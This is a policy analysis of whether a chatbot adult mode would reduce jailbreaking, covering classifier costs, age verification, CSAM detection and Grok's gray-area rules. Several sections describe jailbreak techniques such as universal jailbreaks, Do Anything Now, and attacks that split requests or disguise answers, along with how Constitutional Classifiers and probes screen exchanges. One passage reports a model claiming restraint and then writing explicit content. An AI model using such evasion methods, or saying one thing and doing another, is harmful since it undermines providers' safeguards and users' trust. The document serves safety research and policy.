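This example groups all attempts together, but large providers sort them by topic. OpenAI's report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act described a classifier that checks text and images for separate harms, such as harassment, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, says that OpenAI screens for biological threats with a fast first classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology. That classifier would rarely flag a sex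 scene. If it flags 500 cases and 100 are serious, the serious share stays near 20% regardless of how many people seek erotica.

Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreaks rather than for a topic, so it could flag a jailbreak written to get erotica, but it probably doesn't do so often. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. OpenAI's moderation classifier marked about 5% of user messages in the same logs as sexual. Even if everything Cunningham and colleagues flagged had been sexual, roughly 98% of the sexual material would have passed through. This estimate assumes they used the full collection and not a cleaned version.

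A better classifier can also shrink a pile without any change to the rules. In November 2026 OpenAI released one that detects CSAM in images. From a test on users' uploads, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while detecting about as much abuse (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). An adult mode would have to end 80% of the attempts aimed at adult content to shrink the pile of 10,000 by as much.

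### When the serious harm is also sexual

Sorting by topic helps less when the serious harm is itself sexual. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that users had tried to coax its model into writing stories that sexualised minors. A classifier for sexual content would flag both these attempts and requests for ordinary love scenes. An adult mode could make them easier to tell apart. If adults can get a love scene by asking, someone who still disguises a sexual request is more likely to want something illegal.

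The more lawful attempts stop, the more likely it is that a remaining attempt involves minors. Suppose that 60 attempts involve minors, alongside the 6,000 for lawful content, making up 1% of all sexual attempts. That share rises to 1.4% if 30% of the lawful attempts stop, and to 9% if 90% stop. So disguise becomes a useful warning sign only once nearly everyone with a lawful request uses the permitted route. People who refuse the age check or want lawful material the mode doesn't cover would prevent that.

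### What a provider would save

Permitting adult content would save very little computing. Anthropic's first classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model, but the 2026 version adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Nearly all of that 1% is used to check suspicious exchanges more closely. If a tenth of those exchanges were jailbreaks for erotica, which is probably far too high an estimate, ending them all would save about 0.1% of the computing needed to run the model.

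Staff time is scarcer, but many jailbreaks don't use any. At OpenAI in 2024, an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. Staff checked images that might be CSAM, most violations that could lead to a user losing their account, and appeals. An erotic prompt that the model refused, or that led only to an automatic warning, took none of their time. OpenAI still combines automated detection with human review, but its *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says only that the company's team "may review flagged content".

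OpenAI's published reports make it hard to estimate how many staff hours go to erotica. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no figures for staff or spending. The accompanying counts of moderation actions are a poor substitute, because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for a single piece of content.

OpenAI's work reporting child abuse is clearly growing, and it has nothing to do with lawful adult content. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that passes reports of child abuse to the police. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI may file several reports about one user, and part of the rise may come from having more users or detecting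 more of the abuse. An adult mode wouldn't have reduced this work, although staff who no longer had to review erotica could have helped with it.

OpenAI may well have too few staff to handle reports of harmful replies. In September 2025, researchers using the account of a fictitious 13-year-old reported 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT and received one answer within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This is weak evidence of a staff shortage, since it comes from a single account and OpenAI may have acted on reports without answering them.

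Even if a provider saved staff time, it might not use that time on serious harms. A moderator who knows the rules on erotica could probably learn to review child-safety cases, but couldn't easily learn to judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. A company can also spend the money it saves on something other than safety, as OpenAI planned to when it dropped its adult mode.

### What an adult mode would cost to run

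An adult mode creates new work, starting with the age checks. Staff have to help adults the system mistakes for teenagers and remove minors it lets in. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

This work could easily cancel the saving. If a reviewer had spent five minutes on each of the 1,800 attempts that stop in the middle row of the table, which is a generous estimate, the provider would save 150 hours a month. If the mode attracts 100,000 users and 900 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, each need ten minutes of help with the age check, that help would take up the 150 hours saved in the first month. Later months would require less help, since most people verify only once.

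The provider would also have to make harder decisions about content. If the model wrote some sex scenes instead of refusing them all, both the model and the reviewer who handles a complaint would have to work out how old the characters are. For example, they would have to decide whether a story about two students at an unnamed school is acceptable if the user says in the twentieth message that they are both 19.

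Rules with exceptions are difficult for AI systems to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on identifying which rules had been broken in a conversation, using written policies of about 20 rules each. When the rules did not depend on one another, the best system, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right ones in 54.0% of cases. When some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, it did so in 35.3%.

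A provider would probably do much better than 35%, because it can train a classifier on its own policy and doesn't need a complete list of broken rules to block a reply. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is more relevant, because permitting adult content would replace "no erotica", a rule that stands alone, with "erotica for verified adults, unless a character seems to be under 18 or is a real person", which has a condition and two exceptions.

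Allowing sexual images would add more difficult decisions. In a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said it tries to stop its tools from making any erotic or sexual images, including non-consensual intimate imagery. Under such a ban, the company never has to decide whether the person in a sexual picture is real or has consented. OpenAI's text-only plan would also have avoided these decisions.

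An adult mode that allowed images would also rely more heavily on classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under a complete ban, a filter for sexual images may still catch an AI-generated picture that the CSAM classifier misses. A provider that permitted sexual images of adults would have to loosen that filter. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's new CSAM classifier correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups in the test. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and point out that nobody can tell whether other companies' tools are better, because those companies publish no such figures.

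Better classifiers still need human reviewers. When the AI company fal tried OpenAI's tool, its reviewers confirmed only 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. OpenAI requires organisations using the free tool to be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

An adult mode might still bring in enough subscription revenue that the provider could hire more reviewers than the mode required and assign the extra ones to serious harms. This benefit would come from the revenue, so it would occur even if nobody stopped jailbreaking.

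### Jailbreaks that work on more than one topic

Techniques that people develop for erotica might also help someone who wants instructions for a weapon, as the proposal on OpenAI's forum implied. Some jailbreaks are general. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that reliably gets past safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. One of its examples is Do Anything Now, which many people used in WildChat. Mindgard's prompt worked on one company's model and also on another's.

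But a universal jailbreak can be limited to one domain. A prompt that gets a model to write any kind of sex scene may fail completely on chemistry, especially if the provider has a separate classifier for chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested a model protected by chemical weapons classifiers on jailbreak attempts held out of the training data. The model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. A technique developed for erotica might get the model to start answering a question about chemical weapons, but the classifier would probably cut off the answer.

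People who write erotica are also unlikely to develop the techniques that do beat these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first version was vulnerable to attacks that split up a request or disguised the answer. A disguised love scene is of little use to someone who wants to read it. Such attacks can also make the model much less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

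Reuse is therefore a greater concern for harms that a provider leaves to the model's own refusals. Researchers could estimate how common reuse is by searching logs such as WildChat for people who pasted in a prompt made for erotica and later used the same prompt to ask for something dangerous. They could also check whether techniques tend to appear in sexual conversations before they appear in dangerous ones.

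### Whether fewer people would find flaws

Providers can also learn from the jailbreaks that hobbyists share. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it generate new attacks to train their classifiers. If an adult mode led fewer people to experiment with jailbreaks, providers might learn about fewer flaws.

The loss of jailbreak reports would probably be small, because curious hobbyists like those Inie and colleagues interviewed would keep jailbreaking. The users most likely to stop are those who paste in other people's prompts, and they probably report very little. Few techniques would disappear if they left, since they rely on prompts others have written. A smaller audience might discourage some people from writing and sharing new prompts, but not those who do it for the challenge.

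Providers also learn little from many jailbreaks for erotica. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site for commentary on machine learning research, criticizes academics for continuing to publish new fictional scenarios that get past a model's safeguards, when everyone already knows that role-play can do this. Blocking one scenario leaves the underlying weakness in place, so the next variation works too. The writer's colleagues made the fair objection that even repetitive work brings people into the field and may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Some people who start by jailbreaking models for erotica may become security researchers, but nobody knows how many.

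Providers can also pay people to look for the flaws that worry them most. Anthropic invited 405 people to test an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers of the 2026 version spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. Few people would spend that long trying to get a sex scene that Grok would write on request.

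### Stronger protection without an adult mode

A provider can strengthen its safeguards against helping people make weapons without changing its rules on sexual content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution" listing what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual refusals then generated thousands of example questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The researchers translated and rephrased these, added known jailbreaks, and trained classifiers on the results. One classifier read the user's message, and another read the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it partway through.

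This safeguard required 23.7% more computing and annoyed innocent users by raising the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 in every million. Cunningham and colleagues reduced both the extra computing and the refusals. In their final system, a probe that needs very little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million.

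| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious flaws per 100,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is more certain than the improvement in security. Testers found only one serious flaw in the final system. At the first version's rate, they would have found about four in the same number of attempts, so luck may explain some of the difference. Expert testers using automated tools also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, which participants in the bounty programme had not. Still, Anthropic cut the cost by more than 96% with no sign that protection got worse, and none of the changes related to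 erotica.

The classifiers in these tests covered only weapons. Other kinds of harm each need their own rules and examples, and the method works best when the forbidden material is easy to distinguish from ordinary requests. Sexual abuse is a harder case, but OpenAI has taken a similarly targeted approach to it without permitting any more adult content. Along with its new CSAM classifier, it is adding warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt people who try to find abusive material and direct them to help. It also deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated attempts.

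A provider could even keep its ban on erotica but stop having staff enforce it. The model would still refuse to write sex scenes, and classifiers would still screen for child abuse and other serious harms, but nobody would review an account just for repeated attempts to get erotica. The provider would accept that some of those attempts would succeed. In the example of 10,000 attempts, reviewers would no longer handle any of the 6,000 aimed at adult content, including those by people who would never agree to an age check. This wouldn't reduce jailbreaking, though, and adults who wanted erotica would still need a jailbreak to get it.

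## Whether age checks can separate adults from minors

An adult mode needs an age check that keeps teenagers out and that adults are willing to complete. These aims conflict because the checks that are hardest for teenagers to pass are also the most demanding for adults.

### Four ways to check a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth, or have them tick a box to confirm they are adults, and accept the answer without checking it. This places little burden on adults, but it only keeps out minors who answer honestly.

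Age prediction software estimates a person's age from how they use a service, so the user doesn't have to do anything. It sometimes mistakes adults for minors, since a parent may spend every evening asking about a child's homework, and minors for adults, since some teenagers use a chatbot much as adults do. A new account has very little usage data on which to base an estimate. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's age-check rules, raised doubts about inferring age from behaviour in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*.

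Face estimation software guesses a user's age from a live selfie. This is quick and need not reveal the user's name, but it is least reliable around the legal age limit, because people look much the same at 17 and a half as at 18. A service can require users to look well over 18, but then many young adults will fail and have to prove their age some other way.

The most demanding method is checking an identity document. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the checker reads the date of birth and may compare the portrait with a selfie. This is accurate if the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. But it excludes adults who have no such document, and the checker learns who the user is. RPC's *Online Safety* reports that face estimation and photo-ID matching were the most common methods on the 32 services Ofcom examined, and that account signals were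 among the least used.

### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI combines all four methods. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, describe a process with four steps:

1. People state their age when they create an account. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets the teen version.
2. A model estimates whether the other accounts belong to someone under 18. It considers the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, usage patterns and the general topics of conversation. The estimate can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may receive an email explaining that ChatGPT has moved them.
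3. If the model is unsure or lacks information, OpenAI's policy is to default to the teen version.
4. An adult who ends up there by mistake can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the person is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the teen restrictions and stops predicting that account's age.

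Most adults never reach the verification step. Altman promised erotica to "verified adults", but users whom the model classifies as adults have not verified their age, and OpenAI's settings page doesn't show them the option to do so.

### The 12% error rate

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had "at one point" mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget, summarising the report, said around 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults.

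This calculation assumes that the 100 million are separate people and that the 12% applies to all of them. But teenagers who give their real age at sign-up go straight to the teen version, regardless of the model's prediction. If 40% of them did so and the model misjudged 12% of the rest, the total would be 7.2 million. The total could also be higher than 12 million if minors who lie about their age are harder to detect than those OpenAI used to measure the error. Engadget wrote that the error rate would have meant millions of minors accessing erotic chats, but some of the minors able to access them would not have wanted to.

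Judging the system also requires knowing the share of adults it mistakes for minors, because OpenAI could reduce the 12% to zero by treating everyone as a child. OpenAI does not appear to have published either rate, in March or since.

### Where to set the threshold

A model like this typically gives each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to count as an adult's. The table shows what might happen on a service with 100 million minors and 900 million adults, roughly the size of ChatGPT. The 12% rate comes from a report, and the other rates are invented.

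| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12% (12 million) | 2% (18 million) |
| Stricter | 5% (5 million) | 8% (72 million) |
| Very strict | 1% (1 million) | 25% (225 million) |

Moving from the loose threshold to the very strict one keeps out 11 million more minors but misclassifies 207 million more adults as minors. Because adults far outnumber minors, even a small error rate affects many of them.

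Most adults misclassified as minors under a strict threshold would have no interest in erotica. Those who did would have to verify their age, leave or jailbreak. They would also have more reason to jailbreak than before, because the teen version restricts romantic role-play and graphic violence that the ordinary version may allow. A strict threshold could therefore increase jailbreaking among adults who refuse to verify.

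When OpenAI rolled out age prediction, some adults complained that ChatGPT had put them in the teen version and that proving their age would invade their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. These complaints don't show how often the system mistook adults for minors.

### Early tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT for Teens after OpenAI launched it on August 18, 2026. The testers used about 2,000 prompts and compared the results with those from a similar number of prompts used before the launch.

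In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated October 7, testers reported that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, as it had before the launch. The restriction on sexual content was weaker against indirect prompts. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as though it were the tester's partner.

These protections help only teenagers whom ChatGPT has identified. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a test of whether it would catch those who lie about their age. The testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark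 about how differently people develop "at 13". It never moved any of the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when it is unsure, since a week-old account has almost no history and the user was claiming to be 13. Perhaps the model accepts a stated age of 19 until months of use suggest otherwise. It might also have caught some of the accounts in a longer test. The test covered only a few accounts, all based in the San Francisco area, so it can't provide a new error rate to replace the 12%. But it shows that a 13-year-old who lied at sign-up could go undetected for at least a week.

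This matters less now than it would with an adult mode, because ChatGPT's ordinary version isn't supposed to write explicit stories either. If OpenAI had launched erotica using the same system, the testers' accounts might have had access to it. OpenAI could have avoided this by requiring Persona checks for erotica, but then every adult who wanted it would have had to go through one.

Teenagers whom ChatGPT correctly identifies as minors may still try to jailbreak it. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Business Insider reporter who posed as a 15-year-old and asked for an 800-word essay due the next day. ChatGPT refused, then wrote a slightly shorter essay after a little pushback. Its limits on sex have been much firmer than its limits on homework, but a teenager who wants a sex scene still has as much reason to test them. An adult mode gives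 that teenager no permitted way to get one, so it can only reduce jailbreaking among adults, or among minors who get past the age check.

### Getting around the check

When sexual content depends on an age check, minors who want it have a reason to get around the check. They can use an older person's account or present a fake document or someone else's. When Persona asks for both a document and a selfie, it compares the two, which makes a borrowed passport much less useful.

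Borrowed accounts are a harder problem. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after the account's owner verifies, so if a mother verifies her account and her son also uses it, age prediction won't detect him. OpenAI could keep predicting ages on verified accounts, but that would bother adults who had already proved their age, and avoiding further checks is one of the main benefits of verifying.

People can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location and avoid checks that a site applies only in countries that require them. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) reports tests on 154 adult websites in Europe. Only two enforced age verification wherever the visitor appeared to be, and one more seemed to detect and block VPNs. A VPN should be less useful against OpenAI's age prediction, which is linked to a user's account. It would matter more if OpenAI offered an adult mode in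 only some countries, or asked for documents only where the law required them.

None of these methods counts as a jailbreak, so a provider that wanted to know whether its adult mode had reduced rule-breaking would have to count them separately. That is difficult because a minor who gets past the age check appears as an adult in the provider's records.

### How many adults refuse

No chatbot company has published the share of adults who decline an age check for sexual content. The best substitute is evidence from pornography sites, many of which have had to check ages under recent laws.

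Louisiana was the first US state to require such checks, in January 2023. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied Google searches in Louisiana and states that followed it. They compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of states without such a law, used to estimate what would have happened without one. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The published version, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, gives the same figures.

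Pornhub, the most popular site, blocked everyone in most states with an age-check law, so most of its visitors there never had the chance to verify. Google's search data also don't include anyone's age, and they report searches on a relative scale, so it is impossible to tell how many people moved from one site to another. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that half of adults refuse age checks.

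Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could measure this more directly. They used records from about 550,000 American internet users, all adults, who had installed software that tracked their browsing. For every 100 hours these people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the laws, and people could go on visiting those as before.
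- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

When adults lost access to a site, they used workarounds and still spent 60% as much time there as before. This supports part of the argument for an adult mode, because it shows that many adults will get around a block on lawful sexual material rather than go without. The workarounds also seem to last. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that VPN searches stayed higher for about 20 weeks after the laws took effect.

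Pornhub's blocks also make the study weak evidence of how many adults would have accepted an age check. Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open to anyone who verified their age through an outside company, would be a better test, but it is only one state. Brown and colleagues could not see private browsing, and 87% of the devices in their sample were desktop computers, although people watch most pornography on phones.

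Britain comes closer to a test of whether people will refuse age checks, because Pornhub checks ages there instead of blocking everyone. Pornography services in Britain have had to use "highly effective" age assurance since July 25, 2025. Pornhub reported that its British visitors fell by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*, but Ofcom estimated that visits to pornography sites as a whole fell by only about a third in the first three months. Many of the people who stopped visiting Pornhub must therefore have gone to other sites, only some of which checked ages.

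Others used VPNs. The Independent reported that daily VPN use in Britain rose from about 650,000 people before the rules took effect to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Ofcom suggested that the drop in visitors and the rise in VPN use might reflect "unwillingness or inability" to complete the check. Some of the missing visitors were children, whom the rules were meant to keep out.

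Many people complied with age checks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. This count can't be converted into a compliance rate, because one person may complete several checks and the services included social media and dating apps.

These British figures suggest that the share of adults who accept an age check for pornography is probably between 23% and about 67%, though this is a guess from counts of visits and visitors. The lower figure would be right for Pornhub if everyone who disappeared from the site was an adult who refused the check, but some of those adults would have verified on a site they liked better. The higher figure would be right if refusal only accounted for the fall of a third in visits to all sites, but some people still visiting pornography sites had found one that didn't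 check.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

In the model of substitution, *v* is the share of covered attempts made by people willing to verify. If an adult mode covers 36% of all jailbreak attempts, as in the invented starting case, it reduces jailbreaking by 8% when *v* is 23% and by 24% when *v* is 67%. Both reductions assume that the mode provokes no new attempts.

Chatbot users may be more willing to verify their age than visitors to pornography sites. Someone who objects to Pornhub's age check can quickly find similar videos elsewhere, and Ofcom estimates in its *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services. A person who has spent months writing a novel with ChatGPT would lose more by leaving. Many chatbot users have also already given the provider an email address and perhaps a bank card,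 so proving their age tells the company less that is new.

However, this report is concerned with people who already jailbreak, and they may be more like the VPN users in the American study than the average visitor to a pornography site. Their chats can also reveal more about them than a viewing history would.

The type of check probably matters more than any of this. The British figures describe people who had to take some action to prove their age. With OpenAI's age prediction, adults have to do this only if the system misclassifies them as minors. With the stricter threshold in the table, it would misclassify 8% of adults, and if half of them refused to verify, *v* would still be 96%. In the same invented case, jailbreaking would fall by 35%. This assumes that the system misclassifies adults who jailbreak for erotica no more often than other adults. It might misclassify them more often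 if, for example, they like role-play set in schools, since it uses the topics people discuss to predict their age.

The choice of age check therefore affects both whether adults switch to the permitted route and whether minors stay out. If the provider relies on age prediction alone, almost every adult can use the mode, but so can 5 million minors in this example. If it requires everyone to show a document or their face, far fewer minors get in, but the number of adults who switch could fall by about a third to three-quarters.

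A provider could combine the methods by letting users it predicts are adults read mild love scenes and requiring a document only for explicit material. According to RPC, some social media services already work this way, checking age only when people try to open adult content. This would spare users who want only mild scenes, but people who want the most explicit content, whose requests ChatGPT is now most likely to refuse, would still face the check.

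### What happens to the data

Adults have reasons to hesitate before verifying their age. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), a review of American laws, found that 16 states explicitly list government identification as a way to prove age. It warns that collecting such documents increases the risks of surveillance and data breaches and may deter adults from lawful expression. A stolen photograph of someone's face remains useful for years because it can't be reset like a password.

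OpenAI's arrangement limits some of these risks. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of age, so a breach of OpenAI's systems would not expose identity documents. But a date of birth attached to an account would still help a thief identify who wrote its chats, which are the sensitive part. Private stories leaked from AI Dungeon even though no identity documents were involved.

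People who refuse to verify also give up some privacy, because age prediction analyses what they discuss and when. According to OpenAI's help page, people with eligible accounts can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by verifying with Persona. They can choose whether OpenAI analyses their habits or Persona sees their face, but they may not be able to avoid both if they want the full adult version.

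### What the law requires

As of January 2026, 25 US states had age-verification laws for sexual content, but they fit general chatbots poorly. They typically apply to commercial websites where more than about a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that Reddit falls outside these laws despite hosting a lot of pornography. ChatGPT with an adult mode would probably fall outside them too, since most people use it for other things. A website devoted to erotic chatbots might well exceed the threshold, although it isn't obvious how to measure the "content" of a service that writes its text on request.

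Britain's Online Safety Act requires certain services to protect children from pornography and other harmful material with highly effective age checks. By July 2026, all ten of the most popular pornography sites in Britain and most of the top 100 had them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Across online services more broadly, the share of children asked to verify their age who met a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, so most still met a weaker one. Ofcom also expects generative AI companies to update their risk assessments when they release new features, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025), and an adult mode would be one.

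Italy already requires ChatGPT users to verify their age, even though ChatGPT has no adult mode. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that users there who miss the deadline can lose access to their accounts. The verification company Persona may ask them for both a selfie and an identity document. Someone whose account OpenAI has deactivated can recover it through a different company, Stripe, but that check doesn't change their age status. If they are also in the teen version, they have to verify again with Persona.

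Under a law like Italy's, adults have to prove their age to keep using ChatGPT at all, so an adult mode would require no further proof and would be unavailable only to adults who had already left. Italy would therefore have been a good place to launch an adult mode and measure how many people stopped jailbreaking for erotica.

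## Whether allowing sexual content loosens other limits

A trial in Italy would have had to measure more than jailbreaks for erotica, because an adult mode can satisfy people who want lawful scenes and still weaken the remaining limits. This could happen in four ways. The provider has to make finer distinctions, and some requests will be hard to classify. Conversations can drift from a permitted scene to a forbidden one. Training a model to write erotica might make it refuse fewer requests on other subjects. Rival companies and users may come to expect looser rules.

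### Finer lines

A model that refuses all sexual content doesn't have to determine what kind of sex a request involves. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford University, told Business Insider in September 2025 that a company without a hard line would have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". She was commenting on xAI, whose workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children said a company that allows nudity has to take very strong measures to prevent output involving children.

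Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that the demand for explicit material was not a problem in itself, and she did not argue for a ban. She said the demand becomes a problem when people use the same tools to make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent.

xAI's written instructions for Grok contain a gray area of this kind. The GitHub user pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, published what appears to be a copy of the rules for Grok 4. In January 2026 Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, reported finding several of the same lines on xAI's own public GitHub page. The rules forbid helping anyone to create CSAM, including fictional depictions. But they also put no restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes",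 and they tell the model to assume good intent. They add that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean someone is underage. The model should refuse only when a user clearly intends to do something on the forbidden list.

Suppose an adult asks for a love scene between a customer and "the girl behind the counter" in a café, and gives no ages. Many people call adult women girls, and most baristas are adults, but a 16-year-old can also work in a café. A model that bans erotica would decline regardless of the barista's age, but under Grok's instructions the model should write the scene. Ten messages later, the user mentions that the barista is waiting for her exam results. Those could be university exams, so the user still hasn't shown clear intent to request anything illegal. The model could follow its instructions at every step and end up with a character most readers would take for a schoolgirl.

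Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards to AI developers, told Belanger that a requirement of "clear intent" means nothing in practice because users can hide their intent. He added that even an innocent request can go wrong. For example, someone advertising a swimming school might ask for a picture of a girl model having a lesson. If the image generator associates swimming lessons with children and models with revealing clothes, it may produce an image of a child in revealing clothes. Georges therefore recommends that separate systems check the finished output as well as the request. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content also check both requests and outputs.

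The instructions don't prove that this gray area caused Grok's failures. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns against treating written instructions as evidence of how a system performs. A model may fail to follow a good rule, and other safeguards may make up for a bad one.

For images, a provider may not be able to measure how often its model produces CSAM. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that testing for this carries a legal risk in the United States, because the tester is technically requesting and then possessing illegal material. She and her colleagues had found that fear of this risk discouraged both companies and individual employees from testing. She wanted lawmakers to create a legal way to test.

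Some direct evidence suggests that models apply a total ban more consistently than a partial one. In spring 2025, Lai gave four models 20 requests for romantic or sexual role-play at four levels of explicitness (*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including a request to plan a romantic date. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the mild scenes and refused all five of the most graphic ones, but was inconsistent at the level in between. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent throughout, and sometimes said it would keep things respectful but then wrote the explicit scene. The test was small and companies have since replaced these models, but it suggests that errors cluster near the line between allowed and banned content, wherever the provider puts it.

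Classifiers already perform poorly on exceptions and conditions, and they do even worse when a policy is unfamiliar. In the hardest version of their test, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies around invented concepts, so that a system could not rely on what it had already learned about safety rules. The best system identified exactly which rules were broken in 12.9% of cases, down from 35.3%. A small company might face a problem closer to this version if it gives a general-purpose classifier its own definition of acceptable erotica instead of training its own classifier.

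The reply to Pfefferkorn is that a ban has gray areas too. Users complained that ChatGPT treated a kiss as explicit, and the model has to decide whether a steamy but tasteful scene breaks the rule. But the typical mistakes under a ban, refusing a kiss or allowing a lawful sex scene, do little damage. Mistakes can be much worse in an adult mode, because the uncertain cases include characters who may be children. A ban on erotica therefore works as a buffer around the ban on CSAM, much like the margin Anthropic leaves around its cybersecurity classifiers.

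A provider can permit erotica and keep part of that buffer by requiring the model to establish that every character is an adult before writing anything sexual, and to stop if later details suggest otherwise. In the café example, the model would make the barista 26 and give her a flat and a career, or ask the user for her age. Few people who want a lawful scene would object. This rule is easier to explain than "no erotica" because users can see whom it protects. It is also stricter than Grok's, because the model refuses to write the scene when a character's age is in doubt. Much of the trouble with Grok's instructions comes from how they treat doubt, which is a separate choice from allowing sexual content.

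### Drift within a conversation

A user can steer a permitted love scene, one sentence at a time, towards something forbidden. Some users of role-play companions describe doing roughly this. One participant in *Beyond Her* (2026) repeatedly started sexual conversations with a companion and said he had to be "very careful" not to take them further, because "the system can give you anything". He seems to have relied more on his own restraint than on the service's limits.

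The system can also steer a conversation toward sexual content. Another participant in *Beyond Her* said companions sometimes became too sexual when the participant wasn't looking for that. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of safety in companion chatbots, includes a conversation in which a user with money troubles needs something to post for paying subscribers. The companion, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, agrees to write an explicit scene and asks for the next physical detail. The study classifies this as unsafe, but an adult mode might allow it, since the user could be an adult asking for lawful material. Even then, a provider might not want the model to press for more.

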